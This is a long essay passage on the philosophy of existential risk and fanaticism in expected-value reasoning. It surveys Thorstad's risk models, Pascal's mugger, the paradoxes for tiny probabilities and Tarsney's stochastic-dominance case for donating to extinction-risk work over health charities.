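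Thorstad also doubts that ten billion people will be alive in every future century. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most rich countries and is falling elsewhere. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which worldwide fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born. Preventing extinction would then save at most about 38 billion lives, including those of people alive today, and the biosecurity programme would cost about $660,000 per life saved even if humanity never faced another threat.

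Assuming a constant value per century might seem too pessimistic, since later centuries could be richer or more populous. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of *v* when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times *v* when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 times *v* at the higher risk and almost 50,000 times *v* at the lower. Growth therefore raises the value of the cut most for people who already think humanity is fairly safe. For people who think the risk is 20% per century, even a 10% cut in every century's risk adds only five ninths of *v* if the value per century stays constant.

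### The time of perils

Someone who thinks the present danger is high can still expect a long future if the danger soon passes. Thorstad models the time of perils by supposing that the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

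where *S* is the value of the safe future. The first part is always less than *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety times what we find there, and it can be very large, but it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when the present risk is 20% per century.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
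| 1% | 1.6 *v* | 0.4 *v* | 0.1 *v* |
| 0.1% | 16 *v* | 2.8 *v* | 0.1 *v* |
| 0.01% | 160 *v* | 26.9 *v* | 0.1 *v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day of a dangerous period and can expect a long and happy life if they survive it. If the period is a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it is a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should probably try to enjoy the time left.

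Whether our situation is more like the weekend depends on why the risk would fall. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. For example, if nations merged into a single actor that cared about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as the largest countries do now. That might make it take extinction up to twenty times as seriously, but a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction.

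Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that a sensible society would reduce the risk of extinction towards zero. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move labour and research into safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology, which safety research also advances. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim one at Earth. The model's result also requires society to divide its resources optimally, and the people most worried about extinction say that governments badly neglect these risks.

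Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all such natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 this century, and total existential risk at 1 in 6. A colony on Mars might not survive a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

Thorstad's paper leaves aside a further possibility, that advanced AI will end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. This is a large omission because some of his critics rely on that possibility.

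### A small chance of a vast future

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state in which extinction is practically impossible, and only a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us first. Preventing a catastrophe today is then a hundredth as valuable as it would be if it guaranteed a safe future. But if the future might hold 10^52 happy people, which is one of Bostrom's estimates, losing a factor of a hundred hardly matters. Even if that estimate has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 creates 10^28 lives in expectation.

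The reply also works with smaller numbers. If we give a 1% probability to a future of 10^17 people and count nothing otherwise, Tarsney's biosecurity programme saves ten billion lives in expectation, at $25 each, making it far more cost-effective than vitamin A. The probability could fall to about 1 in 14,000 (0.007%) before the two were equally cost-effective. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give the time of perils hypothesis a probability below 0.1%.

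He adds that being unsure about the size of the future tends to raise its expected value. If your best guess is 10^17 lives but you think it equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average of the two possibilities is about 5 × 10^17, because a future ten times larger adds far more lives than one ten times smaller takes away.

Thorstad answers this kind of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He compares it to a game of naming ever stranger possibilities. He also objects that its users repeatedly assign modest probabilities to the claims they need. They assign one to the time of perils, another to an enormous population and another to the view that tiny probabilities should guide us at all. Each one lowers the value of extinction work by one or more orders of magnitude. Thorstad wants them to argue for these probabilities instead of just assigning them.

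With 10^17 future lives at stake, biosecurity still beats vitamin A after two such concessions, each an independent claim with a 1% chance of being true, but loses after a third. With 10^52 lives, it still wins after nineteen. Thorstad's objection therefore works against the smaller estimate but has almost no force against the larger one. However, hardly anyone who worries about fanaticism would accept a decision that rests on nineteen such claims, because the probability that all of them are true is 1 in 10^38.

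Chappell objected in the comments that Thorstad's published paper had called the arguments for the time of perils merely inconclusive, and that an inconclusive hypothesis can still deserve a 1% chance. Another commenter said they would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000. That is close to the probability at which biosecurity and vitamin A are equally good on Tarsney's figures. Two careful donors could therefore agree on every fact about pathogens and still choose different charities, because one gives a billion-year future a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000.

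### Where the tiny probability has gone

The commenter on the Forum defended extinction work by saying that it addresses a specific and fairly likely way for everyone to die. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the catastrophe is too improbable to worry about. But it doesn't explain why biosecurity should come before vitamin A if that depends on the people who might live over the next billion years. Evidence about laboratory leaks and lethal viruses shows that we might die soon, but not that our descendants will be safe if we survive. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, making the mechanism more plausible adds nothing to the value of removing a given share of the danger.

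A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* noticed that the argument had changed. It used to be that dangerous technology threatens an enormous number of future people. Now it is that the technology, if we handle it well, might remove all other dangers, which gives us a small chance of an enormous number of future people. The commenter thought the extra assumptions would put off many supporters, including funders, and that few people presented the case this way.

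Giving to biosecurity is not necessarily fanatical. A donor might think there is an even chance that the risk of extinction will settle at 0.05% per century after this century. Such a future is worth about 20 trillion lives, or 10 trillion after halving for the even chance, which is enough to put biosecurity ahead of vitamin A on Tarsney's figures. This donor relies on a disputable claim about the future, but not on a minuscule probability that the future will be vast. A donor who thinks such a low risk is almost impossible, and gives to biosecurity only because 10^52 lives would make up for any odds, is reasoning fanatically, as the critics say.

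### The mugger in the pub

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows what can happen to someone who accepts the astronomical numbers. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal, a descendant of Blaise Pascal, to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release an airborne disease that will kill everyone, and that the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the brewery story one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. The stranger replies that the future could hold ten quadrillion people, so buying the pint would save ten lives in expectation.

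Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out from some other cause before it can enjoy that future. The stranger accepts this and lowers the benefit to a tenth of a life. That is still a bargain at £2, so Pascal pays.

The trick still partly works if we leave out future people. Paying £2 for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 8 billion people amounts to £250,000 per life. That is a worse deal than vitamin A but a much better one than Tarsney's biosecurity programme, and it would pass many governments' cost-benefit tests. The fault must lie in Pascal's probabilities, which he made up on the spot and which are far too high for a claim made by a stranger who wants a drink.

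The stranger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will keep mugging him for the rest of his life. Even when he chooses between two grocery shops, he has to remember that one route passes an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty and so cause a nuclear war. Pascal invents a story that favours the shop near the building. It has calming blue packaging and its rival has fierce orange, so his custom might help keep the blue shop open for some future leader who would otherwise make a rash decision. The stranger admires the story but replies that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that the slightest difference is enough to decide where Pascal should shop.

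Suppose choosing the safer shop lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20. If ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, that reduction is worth about three days of one person's life, so Pascal should accept a long detour. The benefit falls to about a fifth of a second if only present lives are at stake, which is too little to justify a detour.

### Carriers and baby universes

Tarsney's example of someone who might be carrying a new pathogen is harder to dismiss, because people do spread diseases before they have symptoms, and a new pathogen has to infect somebody first. Suppose that by skipping a concert tonight, a person would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^18. For the 8 billion people alive now, this reduction is worth about twenty seconds of one person's life, so the person should go. But if 10^17 lives depend on it, it is worth about eight years, and the person should stay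 home every night. The specific mechanism makes no difference here, because nothing suggests that this person is the carrier.

In an actual outbreak, the same behaviour can be sensible. If tests show that one person in fifty in your city has a deadly infection, staying in protects your neighbours from a measured risk. Tarsney does not think rationality requires permanent isolation, even though maximising expected value might. He bases this exception on our uncertainty about how much value the world already contains.

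The Forum commenter's example of a career spent searching for ways to create infinitely large baby universes goes even further. It resembles Dyson's Wager, which also appears in Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022). In both cases, expected value theory favours the speculative research, however small its chance of success.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the chance of creating infinite value is above zero and thinks it outweighs everything else. A commenter replied that if one option has infinite expected value, so do all the others, because some chance of infinite value remains whichever option you choose. For example, the vitamin A donor's grandchild might discover the baby universes. The two careers then have equal expected value, so preferring the search requires a further rule for comparing chances of infinite value.

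No catastrophe threatens anyone in this example, so a person who cares only about people alive today has no reason to join the search. They could support Tarsney's biosecurity programme because it would save 80,000 of those people in expectation, though the same money would save far more of them if spent on vitamin A.

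## Whether acting on a tiny probability is a mistake at all

A donor who funds biosecurity only because the future might hold 10^52 lives is relying on a tiny probability. Most people think this is a mistake, but it is hard to explain why.

Intuitively, nobody should give up a certain good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a better one. Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, suspects that this intuition persuades more people than any other objection, but distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors in one study were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. Many people in another study considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Someone who turns down a one-in-a-trillion chance may be failing to take in the number, but so may someone who accepts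 it. We therefore need arguments that depend less on intuitions about single choices.

### From a sure thing to a long shot

One argument for fanaticism gets from a sure thing to a long shot in small steps. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, or a billion people with a probability of 0.999999. Saving a billion looks much better, because you accept only one chance in a million of failing. Now multiply the probability by 0.999999 again and the number of people by another million. This looks like an improvement too, and so does every later change of the same kind. After *n* steps the probability of success is 0.999999^*n*, which is below one in a million when

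*n* > ln(0.000001) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 13.8 million

If each option is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. So you should give up the certain rescue of 1,000 people for a less than one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. Further steps bring the probability as close to zero as you like.

Wilkinson calls this a continuum argument. It assumes that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a very slight drop in the chance of winning. Tarsney gives the example of a patient who can choose a slightly riskier operation that would greatly improve her life if she survived it. The argument also assumes transitivity, which means that if the second option beats the first and the third beats the second, the third must beat the first.

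The steps are hard to reject partly because the prize grows so much each time, and real prizes can't keep growing like that. If the chain must go from 1,000 lives to 10^52 in 13.8 million steps, each time the probability falls by one part in a million, the prize grows by an average of only about eight parts in a million. Someone who maximises expected value would still take every step, but a cautious person could refuse without looking foolish. The argument therefore supports fanaticism as a principle, which covers prizes of any size, more strongly than it supports any long shot a donor will actually face.

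### Three ways out

Beckstead and Thomas (2021) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. They find all three unpalatable.

Someone who follows a reckless theory must accept the long shot at the end of the chain, with their own life as well as with charity. They would trade any number of certain good years for a gamble that gives them a one-in-a-googol chance of a long enough life and otherwise kills them immediately. Infinite rewards make things worse, because a reckless person would give up any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one.

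Someone who follows a timid theory stops somewhere along the chain, at a point where no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny cut in its probability. For example, they might prefer a 50% chance of saving some huge number of people to a 49.99995% chance of saving any larger number. Wilkinson adds that, in practice, they may need extremely precise probability estimates to know which option their own theory favours.

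Putting a ceiling on value is a more natural way to be timid, but it makes choices depend on things nobody can affect. Suppose that a world with *x* billion happy lives has a value of *x* / (*x* + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. You can either add 1 billion happy lives for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 1,000 billion. If the world contains no other lives, the certain option adds 0.0099 and the gamble adds 0.0091 in expectation, so the certain option is better. If the world already contains 1,000 billion happy lives, the certain option adds about 0.00008 and the gamble about 0.0004, so the gamble is better. The right choice may therefore depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson objects to this, as do Beckstead and Thomas.

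Someone who follows a non-transitive theory can accept every step and still prefer the start of the chain to its end. Whichever option they picked from the whole chain, they would prefer another. A swindler could charge them a small fee for each swap and lead them back to the option they started with.

### The same chance for each person

Tarsney finds another argument for fanaticism more compelling than the continuum argument. It starts from what each person stands to gain. In a simplified version, a machine will pick one of a million dying people at random. Under one plan, doctors save whoever the machine picks, so exactly one person will live. Under the other, they save all million if the machine picks Alice and nobody otherwise.

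Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of survival under either plan. If we should care only about each person's prospects, the plans are equally good. On that view, the long shot becomes better than the certain rescue if a few more people would survive when the machine picks Alice. We can repeat the argument with a billion people or a trillion, if we count people who might exist in the future.

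Tarsney rejects the premise that only individual prospects matter. He imagines that a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years and that humanity can build only one of two spacecraft. The first will work only if the universe is enormous and contains millions of other civilisations. The second will work only if the universe is small and we are almost certainly alone in it. Both possibilities are equally likely, and each individual has the same chance with either spacecraft. Tarsney still thinks it reasonable to choose the second, because then intelligent life will almost certainly continue somewhere, whereas the first leaves about an even chance that the universe will be empty of intelligent life forever.

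Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examined two related arguments, one from Wilkinson and one from Beckstead and Thomas. Like those of the argument from individual prospects, their premises contradict one another if gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes. A fanatic can reply that the premises are true only of finite gambles, but then needs to explain why such natural principles would fail for infinite ones.

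### A game better than all of its prizes

Infinite gambles are also a problem for fanaticism. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss before that. Suppose the prizes are lives saved. Someone who maximises expected value would rather play than receive any prize they could win, because every prize is finite but the expected number of lives saved is infinite. They would therefore always swap what they had won for another game.

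Tarsney uses this to build a trap, and a version of it has three games:

| First head on toss | Probability | Green game | Modest blue game | Generous blue game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 lives | 4 lives | 8 lives |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 lives | 8 lives | 16 lives |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 lives | 16 lives | 32 lives |

The rows continue forever. One blue coin decides both blue games, so the generous game always saves twice as many people as the modest one. A fanatic must choose between them before the toss. If she chooses the generous game, then after seeing the result she may swap her prize for the green game, which uses a different coin.

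She will always want to swap, even if she has just saved a billion people, because the green game has an infinite expected value. She can foresee this, so she treats choosing the generous blue game as choosing the green one. The modest blue game is better than the green one, so she takes it. However the coin lands, she saves half as many people as she would have saved by choosing the generous game and keeping the prize.

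She could resolve in advance not to swap, to avoid the trap. Tarsney doubts that an old plan should override what she rationally prefers when the time comes. He thinks she would do better to reply that rationality can't protect anyone from every such loss when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. Nobody could offer this game with real lives, so the trap is less worrying for a donor than for a theorist. But it does show that fanatics face paradoxes too, as their opponents do.

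### Preferences that go round in a circle

Refusing to act on small changes in probability can make a person's preferences circular. In the earlier example of 1,000 balls, someone gave up a 1-in-1,000 chance of a promised $1,001 for a sure dollar, 1,000 times over, and was certain to lose a dollar overall. If the promised amount is $1,000 instead, she gains $1,000 from the bets and is certain to forfeit $1,000. She ends up where she started, even though she preferred each position to the one before.

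Tarsney proves that the same happens under any rule on which some sure improvement always beats a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes and the baseline. The proof assumes only that every outcome could be better and that we should prefer a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain. Defenders of such a rule can reply that the circles may be very long. With a threshold of one in a billion, every circle could have at least a billion steps, so a swindler would find it hard to exploit them. Tarsney still thinks the circles are too serious a flaw to accept.

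Putting a ceiling on value avoids circular preferences, but it still permits some choices that people find fanatical. Suppose someone who accepts such a ceiling thinks that extinction is unlikely and that the future will be splendid if we survive. Saving one more life adds almost nothing to a world already near the ceiling, so she may prefer even a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction to saving that life.

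### Moderate and permissive views

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares maximising expected value to classical mechanics, which works well for medium-sized objects at ordinary speeds but fails for very small or very fast ones. Maximising expected value may likewise be sound in ordinary choices but fail when probabilities are extremely low and prizes extremely large. A donor could then use it to choose between vaccines and bednets without having to accept every long shot at utopia.

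The comparison is appealing, but physicists have other theories that explain where classical mechanics fails and by how much. A moderate needs a similar theory to decide whether a probability of one in a million, or one in a trillion, is extreme.

Tarsney's middle view, which he calls constrained permissivism, leaves much of this to the individual. He thinks people may rationally put a ceiling on value, as high or as low as they like. They may also have incomplete preferences, preferring neither the long shot nor the safe bet without regarding the two as equally good. But he thinks it is irrational to rank every sure good below some long shot, however tiny its chance, or to ignore small shifts in probability across the board. Someone may still behave almost exactly like a fanatic, maximising expected value in every finite gamble, as long as she does not plan to keep swapping prizes in games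 like the St. Petersburg game.

Critics say that incomplete preferences lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose you have no preference between a career in medicine and one in pandemic prevention. You turn down a medical job with a signing bonus to work on pandemics, then leave for the same medical job without the bonus. Tarsney answers that you can avoid this by planning ahead, and that if you have turned down the job with the bonus, you should intend not to take it later without the bonus. He has also argued against incomplete preferences, in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, written with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears.

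The permissive view seems reasonable given the strong arguments on both sides, but it does little to help a donor decide what to do. On this view, two people who agree about all the facts and values could give to different charities and both be rational.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that stochastic dominance, a much weaker principle than expected value, supports some of the same conclusions. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose one rescue plan saves 10 people if a fair coin lands heads and 30 if it lands tails, while another saves 20 on heads and 10 on tails. The first plan dominates the second because both are certain to save at least 10 people and equally likely to save at least 20, but only the first has a chance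 of saving 30.

| Chance of saving | Plan A (10 or 30) | Plan B (20 or 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 people | 100% | 100% |
| At least 20 people | 50% | 50% |
| At least 30 people | 50% | 0% |

Plan B does better if the coin lands heads, but plan A dominates in the sense that, whatever number you hope to save, A gives you at least as good a chance of saving that many. Fanatics, most anti-fanatics and permissivists can all agree that you should choose A.

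Usually neither a safe bet nor a long shot dominates the other. Suppose the safe bet saves one person for certain and the long shot has a 1% chance of saving 200. The safe bet gives a higher chance of saving at least one person, but the long shot gives a higher chance of saving at least 200. The long shot saves twice as many people in expectation, but someone cautious may still choose the safe bet.

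### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

The comparison changes if we care about how well the whole world goes. Tarsney gives the example of a woman choosing a retirement fund. She ultimately cares about her total wealth at 65, which depends on the fund and on her other assets. Her background uncertainty is her uncertainty about what those other assets will be worth. Similarly, the total value of the world depends on what we do and on many things we can't affect, such as the welfare of animals that died long ago.

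Suppose the value of everything else, measured in lives, is equally likely to be above or below zero (it is negative if suffering outweighs happiness). Suppose also that it has an even chance of lying between about −700 and 700, and that more extreme values are gradually less likely. For the table, I used a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has heavier tails than a bell curve, and added the value of each option to the value of everything else.

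| Chance that the world's total is at least | Safe bet: 1 life for certain | Long shot: 1% chance of 200 lives |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 81.62% | 81.64% |
| 0 | 50.05% | 50.09% |
| 1,000 | 18.41% | 18.43% |

The long shot now gives a better chance of reaching any given total, including totals not in the table, so it dominates. The safe bet makes the difference between reaching a total and missing it only if everything else falls short by one life or less. Saving 200 people makes the difference if everything else falls short by up to 200 lives, which is nearly 200 times as likely. Even with a 1% chance of success, the long shot therefore makes the difference almost twice as often.

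But the effect has a limit. Suppose the long shot is a one-in-a-million chance of saving 2 million people. It still saves two people in expectation, but it can decide whether the total reaches zero at most one time in a million, while the safe bet decides this about one time in 2,000. The long shot therefore doesn't dominate, and it wouldn't even if its prize were larger.

Tarsney proves both points in general. With enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value dominates, provided that very high and very low totals are not too rare. For any given amount of background uncertainty, though, it fails to dominate if its advantage depends on a small enough probability. If the background uncertainty followed a bell curve, the chance of extremely bad totals would fall so quickly that a gamble like the one in the table would never quite dominate.

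Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in economics in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. Under plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice can take that risk into account, respect stochastic dominance and also let people be cautious about small gambles. One way to keep preferring safe bets is therefore to ignore the background risk when deciding.

### What to do with $3,500

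Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, enough to save one life through a health charity. The donation could instead slightly lower the risk of extinction. When the possible future is vast, extinction work dominates if

chance of success > lives saved for certain / spread of background value

The spread is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the possibilities. Tarsney arrives at a figure by considering only past lives on Earth. More than 100 billion people have lived, and we are unsure of the number by billions and don't know how good their lives were on average. Past vertebrates were far more numerous, and we can't be sure whether their welfare was positive or negative. He supposes that an average vertebrate counts for at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human, and takes 10^14 human lives as a safe lower bound for the spread. The threshold is then

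1 / 10^14 = 10^-14

or 1 in 100 trillion.

On his conservative figures for biosecurity, each dollar lowers the risk of extinction by 4 × 10^-17, so $3,500 lowers it by 1.4 × 10^-13. But preventing extinction this century does not guarantee a vast future. Tarsney thinks it would be too pessimistic to give humanity less than a 1-in-100 chance of realising most of its potential if it survives the century. Dividing by 100 puts the chance of success at 1.4 × 10^-15. The other estimates from the previous section give higher figures.

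| Estimate of what money can do | Cut in extinction risk from $3,500 | Chance of securing a vast future | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's figures for biosecurity | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 1.4 × 10^-15 | 7 times too low |
| Greaves and MacAskill on AI safety | 3.5 × 10^-11 | 3.5 × 10^-13 | 35 times higher |
| Todd on extinction risk in general | 3.5 × 10^-10 | 3.5 × 10^-12 | 350 times higher |

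If the conservative estimate is right, the donor may choose either charity without violating stochastic dominance. If either of the other estimates is right, she should choose extinction work, even if she is an anti-fanatic. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would very probably favour extinction work, though he allows for reasonable disagreement. A 1% chance that Todd's estimate is right would be enough to favour it, because that chance contributes 3.5 × 10^-14 on its own. A critic like Thorstad will point out that the 1% is another modest probability that needs a defence.

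Unlike a fixed probability threshold, this test gives the same answer for one donor as for a large programme. Giving a thousand times as much saves a thousand times as many lives and, if each dollar is equally effective, lowers the risk by a thousand times as much. Tarsney would probably also let the possible pathogen carrier go to the concert on this test, because staying home would lower the risk too little to justify missing it.

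### Assumptions that could change the answer

The threshold depends heavily on whether animals count. If only humans count, Tarsney puts the spread at a billion lives or more. With a spread of a billion, the threshold rises to one in a billion, and even Todd's estimate falls below it. With a spread of 10^15, all three estimates are above the threshold. It is strange that the choice between a child's life and biosecurity might depend on how uncertain we are about the lives of ancient fish. Critics made much the same complaint about a ceiling on value, which made choices depend on ancient Egypt.

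The calculation above also assumes that the background is independent of what the donor can achieve. But a donor who is unsure whether life is generally worth living will be unsure about past and future lives for the same reason. If past lives were mostly bad, future lives may be bad too, and saving humanity may do less good than she hopes.

More fundamentally, Tarsney assumes an additive, impartial theory of value, on which the value of the world is the sum of the value of every life, weighted equally. If the donor adds up welfare this way but leaves out people not yet born, $3,500 of extinction work saves about 0.001 lives on the conservative figures, and the same argument favours the health charity. On Todd's figures, extinction work saves 2.8 lives for the same money and still comes out ahead. A strict contractualist compares claims one at a time instead of adding up lives, so the calculation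 is irrelevant to them.

The argument may also fail for someone who cares about the good she personally does. *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems*, a post on the Forum, points out that Tarsney considers the total amount of good in the universe, not the difference one person makes to it. If the donor wants to be reasonably sure that her $3,500 helped somebody, she can still give it to the health charity and save one life, because uncertainty about the rest of the world gives her no reason to change her mind.
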